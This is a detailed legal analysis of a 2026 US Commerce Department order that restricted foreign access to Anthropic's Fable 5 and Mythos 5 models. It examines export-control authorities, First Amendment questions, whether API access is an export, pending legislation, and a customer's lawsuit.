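The current text, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as countries in two groups subject to especially strict controls. BIS also lists agencies from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A different section covers civilian spy agencies.

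BIS defines "military-intelligence end use" narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items, or building something into them, to support a military-intelligence organisation. A GRU officer's use of Fable 5 to break into a bank might not meet this definition. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. But he could rely on the risk that a military-intelligence organisation would get the models, whatever it did with them.

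To require a licence by letter, BIS must find an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" one of these uses or users, but it does not have to prove that anyone has diverted anything. Mayer Brown thought public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave this finding a factual basis, and that seems right for China and Russia. The House members asked for the evidence behind the finding, including which technical tests officials had used and whether other public models had the same abilities.

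Whether this risk can justify a worldwide rule is a harder question. The best argument for one is that spies lie about who they are. A GRU officer could open an account in Germany with a German name and credit card, so blocking Russia would not stop that officer. BIS's controls cover agencies like the GRU "wherever located". Anthropic was also not shipping a machine, so it had no delivery address to check.

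But the rest of the regulation makes little sense as a rule for all foreigners. BIS reviews every application under this section with a presumption of denial, so a British hospital that wanted to use Fable 5 to find flaws in its software would face the same presumption as the GRU. Anthropic's application would have to include all known information about the military-intelligence use or user, but for the hospital there would be none. For users outside the target countries, BIS limits the rule to a fixed list of agencies, which suggests it wanted to catch particular organisations rather than every user that might be concealing a spy.

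The regulation also limits BIS to requiring licences for "specific exports". Commerce could reply that "specific" refers to the two models. Its 2022 letter to Nvidia did cover all sales of certain chips, but only to China and Russia. According to Just Security, Commerce has typically used such letters for particular trading partners, and the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented. If the chance of a disguised buyer were enough, BIS could require a licence to sell a laptop to anyone abroad. The regulation could probably support controls on unverified accounts or suspicious customers, but not on every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

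Harvard Law Review suggests Anthropic could also argue that Fable 5 falls outside the EAR, which do not cover software already widely available to the public. This argument seems weaker, because although hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, Anthropic had not given any of them a copy.

### The case for acting first

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who once advised the Justice Department on national security, took the government's legal position more seriously than many critics did. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, he called the legal framework "facially plausible". He thought officials would have to defend a total ban as a precaution. If Anthropic's filters cannot reliably stop Fable 5 from helping hackers, and the company cannot tell which users are spies, officials might reasonably block everyone until it can do one or the other.

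Urgency makes this argument stronger. Someone who learns of a jailbreak can share it within minutes, and a hacker needs only brief access to find a flaw and write code to exploit it. Officials could not recover that code later. A mistaken shutdown costs customers money and may leave defenders without a useful tool, but the government can reverse it within days.

Judges also tend to defer to the executive's predictions of national security threats, so they would probably be reluctant to rule that officials had overestimated the GRU. But in *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to the agency that enforces them. Commerce would therefore get more deference on how dangerous the models were than on whether it could skip a step in section 4817.

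It would also help if the government explained its reasons. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If officials wrongly believed that no public model was comparable, the order removed one source of danger and left others in place.

Even a real emergency would not explain the order's full breadth. Commerce could have exempted Anthropic's own staff and known customers, such as allied governments, while the company checked everyone else. *Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law about a different set of controls, argues that ECRA "is not a blank check" and that Congress requires controls to be narrowly targeted when the United States acts alone. This order covers the whole world for an indefinite period, so it is hard to describe as narrowly targeted.

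### The alternatives

Commerce could instead have listed the models under an ECCN. BIS needs time to write a new listing but can make it take effect at once, as it did in January 2025. It would have had to say publicly which models it was controlling, and OpenAI and Google would have faced the same rule as Anthropic. It could also have exempted allies. Harvard Law Review considered this path unlikely because the administration had rescinded 4E091, the ECCN for model weights, but that code was still in the regulations. Commerce could have announced that it would start enforcing it, although this would have controlled copies of the weights and would not have restricted ordinary users.

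For urgent cases, BIS has a temporary category called 0Y521, where Y is replaced by a letter showing whether the item is equipment, software or technology. BIS can use it for an item that is not yet on the list if the item would give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or if there are foreign-policy reasons to control it. Defense and State must agree. The listing lasts a year, and BIS can extend it while it works on a permanent one. In January 2020, BIS used it for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images, and required a licence to export the software to any country except Canada.

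Mayer Brown suggested using the 0Y521 category for AI models once the government had worked out which technical features worried it. That category would have been a much better basis for a nearly worldwide control than the military-intelligence rule. Using it would have taken longer than a day, but it exists for technology that develops faster than the ordinary list can be updated. Like any other listing, a 0Y521 listing would not have made access to a model an export.

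The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind the 2024 proposal on cloud customers, would have avoided that problem because it covers services as well as exports. The Treasury Department already uses IEEPA to bar some cloud services for Russia. Treasury can also sanction named hackers or companies immediately, and American providers must then stop serving them. But Harvard Law Review found no close equivalent of the is-informed letter in Treasury's system.

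Congress also limited IEEPA by exempting "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to use IEEPA against TikTok, partly because people use the app to share such materials. In a case about sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the ACLU's *Amended Complaint* (2025) relies on the same exemption to defend Americans who want to provide services involving speech.

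The exemption for informational materials may not cover a chatbot's answers, even though they are usually just text. Treasury interprets the exemption as covering only materials that already exist, and Fable 5 writes its answers on request. Congress also excluded some exports that the government controls for national security or to stop the spread of weapons, so the exemption is much more likely to cover an essay on Roman history than working code for breaking into a power station.

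In section 4817(b)(4), Congress barred Commerce from using that section to control technology covered by the IEEPA exemptions. Harvard Law Review calls the informational materials exemption a limit that the EAR lack, which is not quite right for section 4817. If the models are informational materials, section 4817, one of Lutnick's two grounds, fails for the same reason that IEEPA would.

Commerce also has rules on the supply chain for information and communications technology, based on Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019 and which also relies on IEEPA. Commerce used them in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Harvard Law Review points out that the rules are meant for imports and require officials to decide which countries or people are foreign adversaries. They are poorly suited to restricting exports of American software.

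*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) mentions the State Department's weapons rules as another possibility. These rules cover some services as well as goods, so they might apply to API access. But to use them, the government would have to treat a model that people also use for homework and office work as a weapon, or at least as closely connected to one.

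| Power | What it could reach | Speed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4817(b)(1) | Exports of an identified emerging technology | Immediate by letter, once identified | Interagency process, public comments, informational-materials exemption |
| Section 744.22(b) | Exports of anything subject to the EAR | Immediate by letter | Risk must involve military intelligence from ten countries |
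| New ECCN | Exports of the weights, software or technology described | Can be immediate once written | Must be published; access may not be an export |
| 0Y521 | Exports of items not yet listed | Faster than a permanent listing | Defense and State must agree; temporary |
| IEEPA | Services and other dealings with foreigners | Immediate after an emergency declaration | Informational-materials exemption |
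| Supply-chain rules | Technology from foreign adversaries | Usually months | Meant for imports |

### The First Amendment and encryption

Using any of these powers might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. If model weights or a model's answers are speech, requiring an export licence could be a prior restraint.

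The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. The government moved most encryption to the EAR during the case, so the courts eventually considered the same regulations that Lutnick later used.

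A federal judge ruled for Bernstein, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed 2–1. The panel held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences and that applicants could not get a court to review a refusal promptly. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The panel's opinion is therefore influential but not binding.

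Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a class. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code even though a computer can also run it. The court did not decide whether the licence requirement was constitutional, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules. In 1996 a judge in Washington had upheld the government's refusal to let Philip Karn, an engineer, export encryption code on a disk, although the government had allowed the export of the same code in a printed book.

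These cases help developers most when the exported material is something people use to communicate. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that weights differ from source code because weights mainly tell a machine what to do. A programmer can read Bernstein's code and learn how his encryption works, but nobody learns much by reading the billions of numbers in a model's weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also concluded that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

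An essay in Lawfare argued the opposite, that language models are "pure speech" because people make them from speech. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrow rule. This argument goes too far, because a shipment of printing presses is not speech even though the presses produce speech.

A model's answers are easier to defend as protected speech than its weights, because people read the answers. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases part of its case on the right to receive information and on developers' right to editorial control. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, another Lawfare essay, replies that a chatbot's answers are not messages from one person to another. For example, if ChatGPT's answer ranks Paul above the other Beatles, its developers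 may well disagree. This weakens the claim that developers speak through the model, but it does less to weaken users' claim to receive information. Someone who asks a model to explain a law has an interest in reading the explanation, whatever its source.

The government could argue that it was restricting Fable 5's capabilities rather than speech. Courts usually apply a more lenient test to rules that don't target the content of speech. The Supreme Court applied that test in January 2025 when it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, because Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data. But Congress had passed that law after long debate, while Lutnick acted by letter in a day. Even under the more lenient test, the government may not restrict much more speech than necessary, and the June order covered recipes and essays as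 well as code for hacking.

Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but Anthropic does, as do foreigners living in the US, such as the German student in Boston. Mark and Scher thought restricting API access would be a prior restraint. If so, the regulations' old weaknesses would matter again, because an applicant can still wait months for a decision and Congress has closed the usual route for suing over export decisions.

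Later in 2026, Thorlin argued in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings had left the government only a narrow path to regulating models with published weights. Vagle (2026) wrote in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it was unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections. That is sensible, since clear standards and quick access to a judge would also help companies whose models are not speech.

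A separate First Amendment claim does not depend on whether AI is speech. The government may not punish a company for its opinions, even by using a power it otherwise has. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) describes a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon over the supply-chain designation. To make the same claim about the export order, Anthropic would need better evidence that officials acted because of its views on military AI than has emerged so far.

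## Whether giving someone access to a model is an export

Commerce can require an export licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. The June 12 order therefore depended on whether Anthropic exported anything when a foreigner used Fable 5. Sending a copy of the model to Germany would clearly be an export, but the existing regulations mostly suggest that having the model answer a German customer's question is not.

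Lutnick's wording left unclear whether giving someone access to a model counted as exporting it. The sentence that imposed the requirement, as Bloomberg quoted it, referred to exporting or transferring "the Mythos or Fable models" and did not mention access. According to Cyber Security News, a trade publication, the order covered taking a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. None of these obviously describes a conversation with a chatbot, though all of them would make sense for a file on a hard drive.

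Commerce evidently meant the order to cover conversations with the model too. Reddie reported that when Lutnick partly relaxed the order on June 26, he exempted a list of organisations "and their foreign national employees". There is no sign that Anthropic had given these organisations copies of the weights, so they would hardly have needed an exemption unless Commerce thought using the model was an export. Mayer Brown also understood the order to treat API access as a release. Whether the EAR allow this is a separate question.

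### Three readings of the order

Rozenshtein identified three things the order might control: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, or any access to the running model.

| Reading | Controlled item | When an export or release happens | Whom the control reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The files of numbers that make up the model | Someone sends the files abroad or reveals them to a foreign person | Foreign staff who handle the files, and anyone abroad who would get a copy |
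| Dangerous outputs | Answers containing controlled technology or code | Such an answer leaves the country or reaches a foreign person | Users abroad and foreign users in the US who get such answers |
| Any access | The running model | A user sends a prompt and gets a reply | Every foreign person, and everyone outside the US |

### The weights

The EAR define technology as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of an item. A model's weights seem to qualify, because a computer cannot run the model without them. BIS also classed weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091 in January 2025. Sending them to a server in Germany would be an export, because it would be a "transmission out of the United States" under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016).

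Foreign staff inside the United States are a slightly harder case because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program. Weights resemble object code in that a computer can use them but a person learns very little by reading them. If a court treated weights as object code, a foreign engineer in San Francisco could work with them without a deemed-export licence, although sending them abroad would still be an export.

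Commerce has a good argument that model weights are not object code. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* defines a program as "a sequence of instructions" and object code as the form source code takes once it is compiled to run. Weights are not instructions, and nobody compiles them from source code. In 2025, BIS also made an exception so that companies could share controlled weights with many of their foreign employees, which would have been unnecessary if sharing weights could never be a deemed export.

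Anthropic could not rely on the exclusion for published items here, because, unlike the developers of open models, it had never published the weights.

The weights reading is therefore legally the strongest, but it would have done little about the jailbreak. Customers never received the weights, so Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 online for all of them and restricted only some of its own staff. Rozenshtein pointed out that these restrictions might have shut out researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. He thought that over time, such a rule would make it very hard for American AI companies to hire foreign researchers.

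### Dangerous outputs

If someone in Germany asks Fable 5 how to break into a power station's control system and gets working instructions, those instructions have left the United States even though the model's weights have not. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release can happen through "oral or written exchanges" of technology, and a chatbot's reply is plausibly part of a written exchange. Commerce would have to prove only that the answer contains controlled technology, not that it reveals anything about the model.

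Rozenshtein thought the definition of technology arguably covers such answers, because they could be information necessary to develop or use something else that the EAR cover, such as software for cyberattacks. BIS had left room for this argument in 2014, when it told a cloud company that online software might sometimes involve an export of technology.

How many of a model's answers would count as exports of controlled technology depends partly on how BIS defines "required". Much of the technology on the control list is controlled only if it is "required" for a controlled item, meaning it is "peculiarly responsible" for the features that make the item controlled. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer can make a 399 MHz version with three production methods but needs two more to reach 400 MHz. Only those two are "required",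 even though the manufacturer uses all five to make the controlled version.

Under this test, a general explanation of how computer networks work would not be "required" for a hacking tool, even though its builder has to understand networks. Instructions for exploiting a flaw that nobody else has found might be "required." The test would leave most answers about cybersecurity uncontrolled.

The statute and the current EAR definition of technology both use the word "necessary". Mayer Brown wrote that the EAR use "required" instead, a word BIS does use in a note about which technology is subject to the EAR. Commerce could argue for "necessary", the looser word, especially since it relied on a military-intelligence rule that also covers unlisted items. Under either word, it would have to identify an item that the information helps someone develop or use, and Mayer Brown found none in the letter.

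Commerce may find it easier to show that an export took place when the model's answer is a computer program. If Fable 5 writes source code for a user in Germany, Anthropic has arguably sent software out of the United States, whether or not the code is also technology. Most such programs would not need a licence, but BIS might be able to require one for a program that breaks into power stations, without having to claim that the model itself had left the country.

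BIS said in 2009 that a cloud provider is not normally the exporter of its customers' results. Anthropic could cite this as an objection, but it is weaker for AI. The cloud customers supplied the data and ran the calculations themselves, while a Fable 5 user may receive information that came only from the model.

A more serious problem for Commerce is that Lutnick's order, as Harvard Law Review points out, required a licence for the two models themselves and did not refer to individual outputs. Lutnick could have required a licence for specific outputs, such as working attack code, and left Anthropic to block or review requests for them. Anthropic might have found this difficult, but it would not have had to stop a German student from asking for help with an essay.

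Most of what a chatbot tells people is also outside the EAR. BIS said in 2016 that information that is not technology is "per se not subject to the EAR". This covers recipes, poems, and probably most of the help the student would get.

Even some technical answers would fall outside the EAR because the information in them is already published. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology is not subject to the EAR if it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on a public website. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only known flaws. If details of those flaws were already on public websites, BIS could not control an answer that merely repeated them, even if it helped a hacker. A new attack program that Fable 5 wrote for one user would not count as published.

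### Any access to the running model

Treating access itself as an export is the only interpretation that explains why Lutnick's order covered everything foreigners might do with the models, but it is also the hardest to fit into the regulations.

To treat a German customer's use of the model as an export, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic transmits the model out of the United States when it answers a prompt. But the model stays on Anthropic's servers, and only the answer leaves. Reddie called this "access to capability rather than possession of technology". BIS had told cloud companies much the same thing since 2009.

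When a foreign customer uses Anthropic's model in Chicago, nothing needs to leave the country. To treat that access as an export, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic releases technology or source code. Harvard Law Review argues that this is a considerable stretch, because the user does not see the source code, weights or architecture. Calling the chat a written exchange does not solve the problem, because a user can exchange messages with a model without receiving the technology behind it.

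The exclusion of object code further weakens the argument. An Ohio company can give an Indian engineer in its office the object code of a controlled program without a deemed-export licence, as long as she does not receive the source code or other controlled technology. She then has a working copy of the program. Someone who sends prompts to Fable 5 receives no copy of the model, so it would be strange to require a licence for that person's access but not for hers.

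Commerce could reply that a model is technology, not software, so the exclusion for object code is irrelevant. But it would then have to show that the model's answers reveal the technology, which is the original difficulty. The EAR list "models" among the forms that technology can take, next to blueprints and diagrams, but this doesn't help Commerce either. Mayer Brown traced the word back to at least 1996, long before chatbots were a regulatory concern.

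BIS's 2016 statement that potential access is not a release also counts against treating access to a model as an export. In the same rulemaking, BIS proposed to control the transfer of passwords and other information that would let someone open encrypted technology, if the transfer would "cause or permit" a release. Five commenters objected that an export happens only when something is actually exported or transferred, and BIS changed the words to "result in". An ordinary Anthropic login does not decrypt the weights, so this rule does not cover it.

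Perhaps the best precedent for Commerce is the December 2024 rule on software keys, which controls the means of using a program as well as the program. But a software key is an item that the seller sends to the customer, usually to unlock a product the customer already has, whereas a Fable 5 user has no copy of the model to unlock.

BIS's examples of published information include subscriptions open to any individual who wants to buy the information, which gives some support to the argument that Fable 5 counts as published. But a Fable 5 subscriber does not receive the model, whereas a journal subscriber receives the articles and can share their contents. Anthropic also prohibited access from China, which weakens its claim to have made the model available to everyone.

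The exclusion has exceptions, which BIS wrote into its public regulations. BIS still controls some encryption software and some computer files for making guns after someone publishes them. It could add a similar exception for dangerous AI models, but had not done so when Lutnick sent his letter.

### Copying a model through its answers

The government could argue that giving access to a model gives away the technology because of distillation. In distillation, a company sends a model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to answer similarly, without needing the original's weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned, as Harvard Law Review notes, that foreign developers such as DeepSeek have done this to its models, so it would have trouble denying the danger.

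The argument has some basis in the definition of technology. If a Chinese developer needs Fable 5's answers to build its own model, Commerce could treat the collected answers as information necessary to develop that model. The distillation argument would then be a version of the outputs argument, in which thousands of harmless answers become controlled technology once someone collects them.

Harvard Law Review replies by pointing to object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, though this is slow and difficult. BIS excluded object code from deemed exports despite knowing this. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may work better than reverse engineering. But the reply is still strong, because someone who has object code has the program itself, while someone can use a model without having a copy of it.

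Another problem is that very few users are distilling models. If copying a model took a million questions, a user who asked ten a day would need about 274 years. Commerce might be able to restrict accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, or companies it knows are copying American models, but that would not justify treating an ordinary user's question as an export.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic would be the one breaking the law. Under BIS's 2016 approach to hacked databases, a developer that secretly distilled Fable 5 would be responsible for any release, and Anthropic would be liable only if it knowingly helped. Knowing that some customers may try to copy the model is different from knowing which ones are doing it.

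BIS could guard against extraction without treating every use of a model as an export. Its AI Diffusion Rule had already limited how fast information could leave through some interfaces, though mainly to prevent theft of the weights.

### Blocking everyone because the safeguards failed

Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to argue for a precautionary ban, starting from the view that a model's outputs can be exports. The argument would be that if a jailbreak defeats Fable 5's filters, any user might get dangerous code, so blocking all foreign users is the only sure way to prevent an unlicensed export of that code.

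This is the government's most practical argument, and it explains why officials acted after Amazon's warning rather than when Anthropic released the model. But it depends on how much the jailbreak let users do, which is disputed.

Even if the officials were right about the jailbreak, there is a legal problem. Most of Fable 5's answers contain no technology, so Commerce would be using its power over a few exports to stop many answers that it has no power to license. Customs officers who suspect that one container in a port holds missile parts might also stop all of them while they search, but every one of those containers is at least on its way out of the country.

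The military-intelligence rule allows Commerce to act on a "risk" that an export will reach the wrong people, without waiting for harm. The rule does not make an activity an export just because the activity is risky.

A court might still accept a short ban as a way to enforce a valid control on outputs, particularly if officials could show that the filters had failed completely. It would be less likely to accept a ban that lasted "until further notice" and covered people Anthropic had already checked.

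### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA as a separate activity alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines the term as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item in a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

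The bill would not itself require anyone to get a licence. Commerce would first have to decide what to control. It would have to keep one committee in each chamber informed about any regulations it planned, but would not need the committees' approval.

Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that current law did not "explicitly" cover such access. The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill 51–0, and the House passed it 369–22 on January 12, 2026. All the votes against came from Republicans (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026).

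Mayer Brown regards the bill as evidence that Commerce did not already have this power, since Congress would otherwise have no reason to grant it. The House also added remote access alongside exports throughout the statute, which supports this view because the addition would be odd if remote access were already a kind of export.

But judges usually give little weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed, and House members in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018. Amo's word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that the law covers remote access implicitly, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

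House members talked mainly about chips in the debate. Their standard example was a Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips and instead rents them in a foreign data centre. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said, "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, came closer to the Anthropic dispute when he mentioned access to "tools designed for offensive cyber operations", but nobody discussed ordinary use of a chatbot.

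The bill that the House passed covers any "foreign person", although Baumgartner told the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. If it became law, Commerce could probably use it to restrict a British hospital's access to Fable 5, provided the model was subject to ECRA and the Secretary made the necessary determination.

The Senate had not passed the bill by August 2026, when PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it as with the Senate Banking Committee. David McCormick of Pennsylvania introduced a separate Senate version in December 2025, which went to the same committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Either bill will expire if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

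### Five people under each reading

The table below shows these differences for particular people who want to use Fable 5 or work on it, assuming the order is in force. The last column shows whether Commerce could restrict them under the Remote Access Security Act if it became law.

| Person | Weights | Dangerous outputs | Any access | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer in San Francisco who handles Anthropic's weights | Yes | Only for controlled answers | Yes | Yes, when working over a network |
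| Indian citizen in Boston with a green card | No | No | No | No |
| German bank in Frankfurt using the API | No | Only for controlled answers | Yes | Yes |
| US citizen using the chatbot in Paris | No | Only for controlled answers | Yes | No |
| Canadian employee of a US customer, working in Chicago on a visa | No | Only for controlled answers | Yes | Yes |

The Canadian engineer is the clearest case for a licence. If the weights are technology, Anthropic releases them to her when she opens the files, and this is a deemed export to Canada. Lutnick's order had no exception for allies such as Canada. If Anthropic moved her to a job without access to the weights, she would need a licence only under the other two readings.

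The Indian citizen does not need a licence under any reading, because his green card makes him a lawful permanent resident and so not a foreign person. BIS's *Deemed Exports* confirms that permanent residents are exempt. Albergotti wrote that the government had told Anthropic to limit the models to US citizens, but this leaves out permanent residents like him.

The German bank wants to use Fable 5 to find flaws in the bank's software. The bank never receives the model's weights, so a control on them does not affect it. Under the outputs reading, the bank could freely ask for a summary of its lending rules, but it might need a licence for a program that exploits one of the flaws. That requirement is uncertain because BIS's rules on computers separately define "vulnerability disclosure", which includes analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it. Under the access reading, Anthropic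 would need a licence before answering any of the bank's questions.

Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals, which would not cover the American in Paris. But Lutnick also required a licence for exports to "any destination worldwide", and an ordinary export depends on where something goes, not on who receives it. Sending her the weights would therefore be an export to France. If giving someone access to the model counts as sending it to them, her access would also need a licence while she was in France.

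BIS has exceptions for Americans dealing with each other. One covers transfers within the United States between people who are not foreign persons, and another covers transfers between such people within the same foreign country. Neither applies to her because Anthropic's servers are in one country and she is in another. The Indian citizen would have the same problem if he went to Paris on holiday.

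A Canadian employee using the chatbot in Chicago is the hardest case for Commerce to treat as an export. Nothing goes abroad, so Commerce has to call her access a release of technology or source code, but the chatbot shows her neither the model's technology nor its source code. If she worked from Toronto, Commerce could at least say that something had left the country.

A foreign employee might use Fable 5 without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to companies, warned that access could come through an internal tool or an automated agent that passes requests to the model. Some of these tools switch to the newest model automatically. A company that treated access as an export would therefore have to find out which of its systems used Fable 5 and which foreign employees used those systems, directly or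 indirectly.

### Which reading fits the text

The text of the EAR best supports treating the sharing of model weights as an export. BIS had already classed weights as technology, and sending or showing them to someone is close to what export rules have always covered. Particular model outputs, especially working attack code, are arguably exports, but Commerce would need an order that identified those outputs and explained why they are controlled.

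Treating access to a model as an export is the weakest reading, particularly for foreigners inside the United States. The argument is stronger for users abroad, because something leaves the country and BIS defines an export as a transmission "in any manner". Harvard Law Review notes that Congress appears to have accepted BIS's power to count deemed exports as exports, so BIS might be able to strengthen the argument by adding remote access to the definition in the same way. But judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of its statute, and a new regulation would not show that Lutnick already had the power in June.

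In an August 3 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), five senators asked Lutnick and five other officials whether the administration would use export controls to restrict foreigners inside the United States, and how this would be consistent with existing law. The current rules probably allow such restrictions for a foreign engineer who handles a model's weights, but not for a foreign employee who only asks the chatbot questions.

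## June 13 to July 2026: Congress, a lawsuit and the withdrawal of the order

The order stayed in force for 18 days. Four House members asked Lutnick to justify it, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn it. Lutnick withdrew it in two steps, on June 26 and June 30, before any court had ruled. The withdrawal followed daily talks with Anthropic about its safeguards and its future dealings with the government.

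### Twelve questions from the House

Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu of California and Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida wrote to Lutnick on June 18. Obernolte and Lieu had led the House's task force on AI in 2024. The four members asked Lutnick twelve questions, several about the legal basis for the order and the evidence behind it. They did not call the order unlawful or ask him to withdraw it.

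In four questions about how the order might end, the members asked what criteria Commerce would use to withdraw the licence requirement, restore public access or grant a licence, and who in the administration would decide. Anthropic needed these answers too, because a company can't easily meet criteria it hasn't been given. The members also asked whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers, and whether it would write a public rule if it wanted to control such models generally.

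They asked for a reply by June 26 and offered to discuss classified material in private, according to the text Rep. Liccardo's office published. It is unclear whether Commerce replied, and a classified briefing might have left no public record. Kessler answered part of one question in July, when he told another committee that no interagency review had taken place. In August five senators were still asking how far the administration thought its powers extended, so Congress evidently lacked a full answer.

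### Legion's lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington. Legion's software, which depends on Anthropic's models, drafts motions and other court papers from the case documents that lawyers upload. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order applied directly to them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

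Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and to block it with a preliminary injunction while the case continued.

To get such an injunction, a company must show that it is suffering harm that winning the case later could not repair. Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could not regain ground lost to competitors during the shutdown. This was probably an exaggeration, because Fable 5 had been available for only a little over three days, as Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* pointed out, and Legion could still use Anthropic's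 other models. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, made a stronger point when he asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

Anthropic did not join the lawsuit. When reporters asked about it, the company said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July 31 notice from the law firm that represented Legion. Legion might have been able to continue, because the government usually cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping what it was doing if it remains free to start again, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But with access restored, Legion had little reason to keep paying for a test case.

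### Why the courts could do little

Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would probably have failed quickly, because Congress exempted ECRA decisions from the Act's usual court review. A judge could not overturn the order merely because officials had reasoned badly or lacked evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous.

A company can still argue that an official has gone beyond the powers Congress granted, but this is very hard to win. FedEx sued BIS on this ground, objecting that BIS could penalise it for carrying a package that broke the export rules even if FedEx did not know what was inside. Judge John Bates dismissed the case in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). The appeals court in Washington agreed in 2022, holding that the agency must have clearly departed from its mandate, not just made an ordinary legal mistake. Legion sued in the same district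 court, which has to follow the appeals court's ruling.

In a 2025 case about nuclear waste storage, the Supreme Court described the test even more strictly. It said a challenger must show that the agency violated a specific statutory prohibition.

Critics of the June order would therefore have found it harder to win in court than their arguments suggest. A judge might have thought Lutnick was wrong to treat access to a model as an export, but still decided that the mistake was not clear enough for the court to intervene.

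Legion's IEEPA claim was relevant even though Lutnick had not relied on that law, because IEEPA's exemption for informational materials also limits section 4817 of ECRA, one of his two grounds. The exemption is the kind of specific prohibition the Supreme Court had in mind. Legion would still have had to prove that Fable 5 counts as informational material, and even then Lutnick could have relied on the military-intelligence rule instead.

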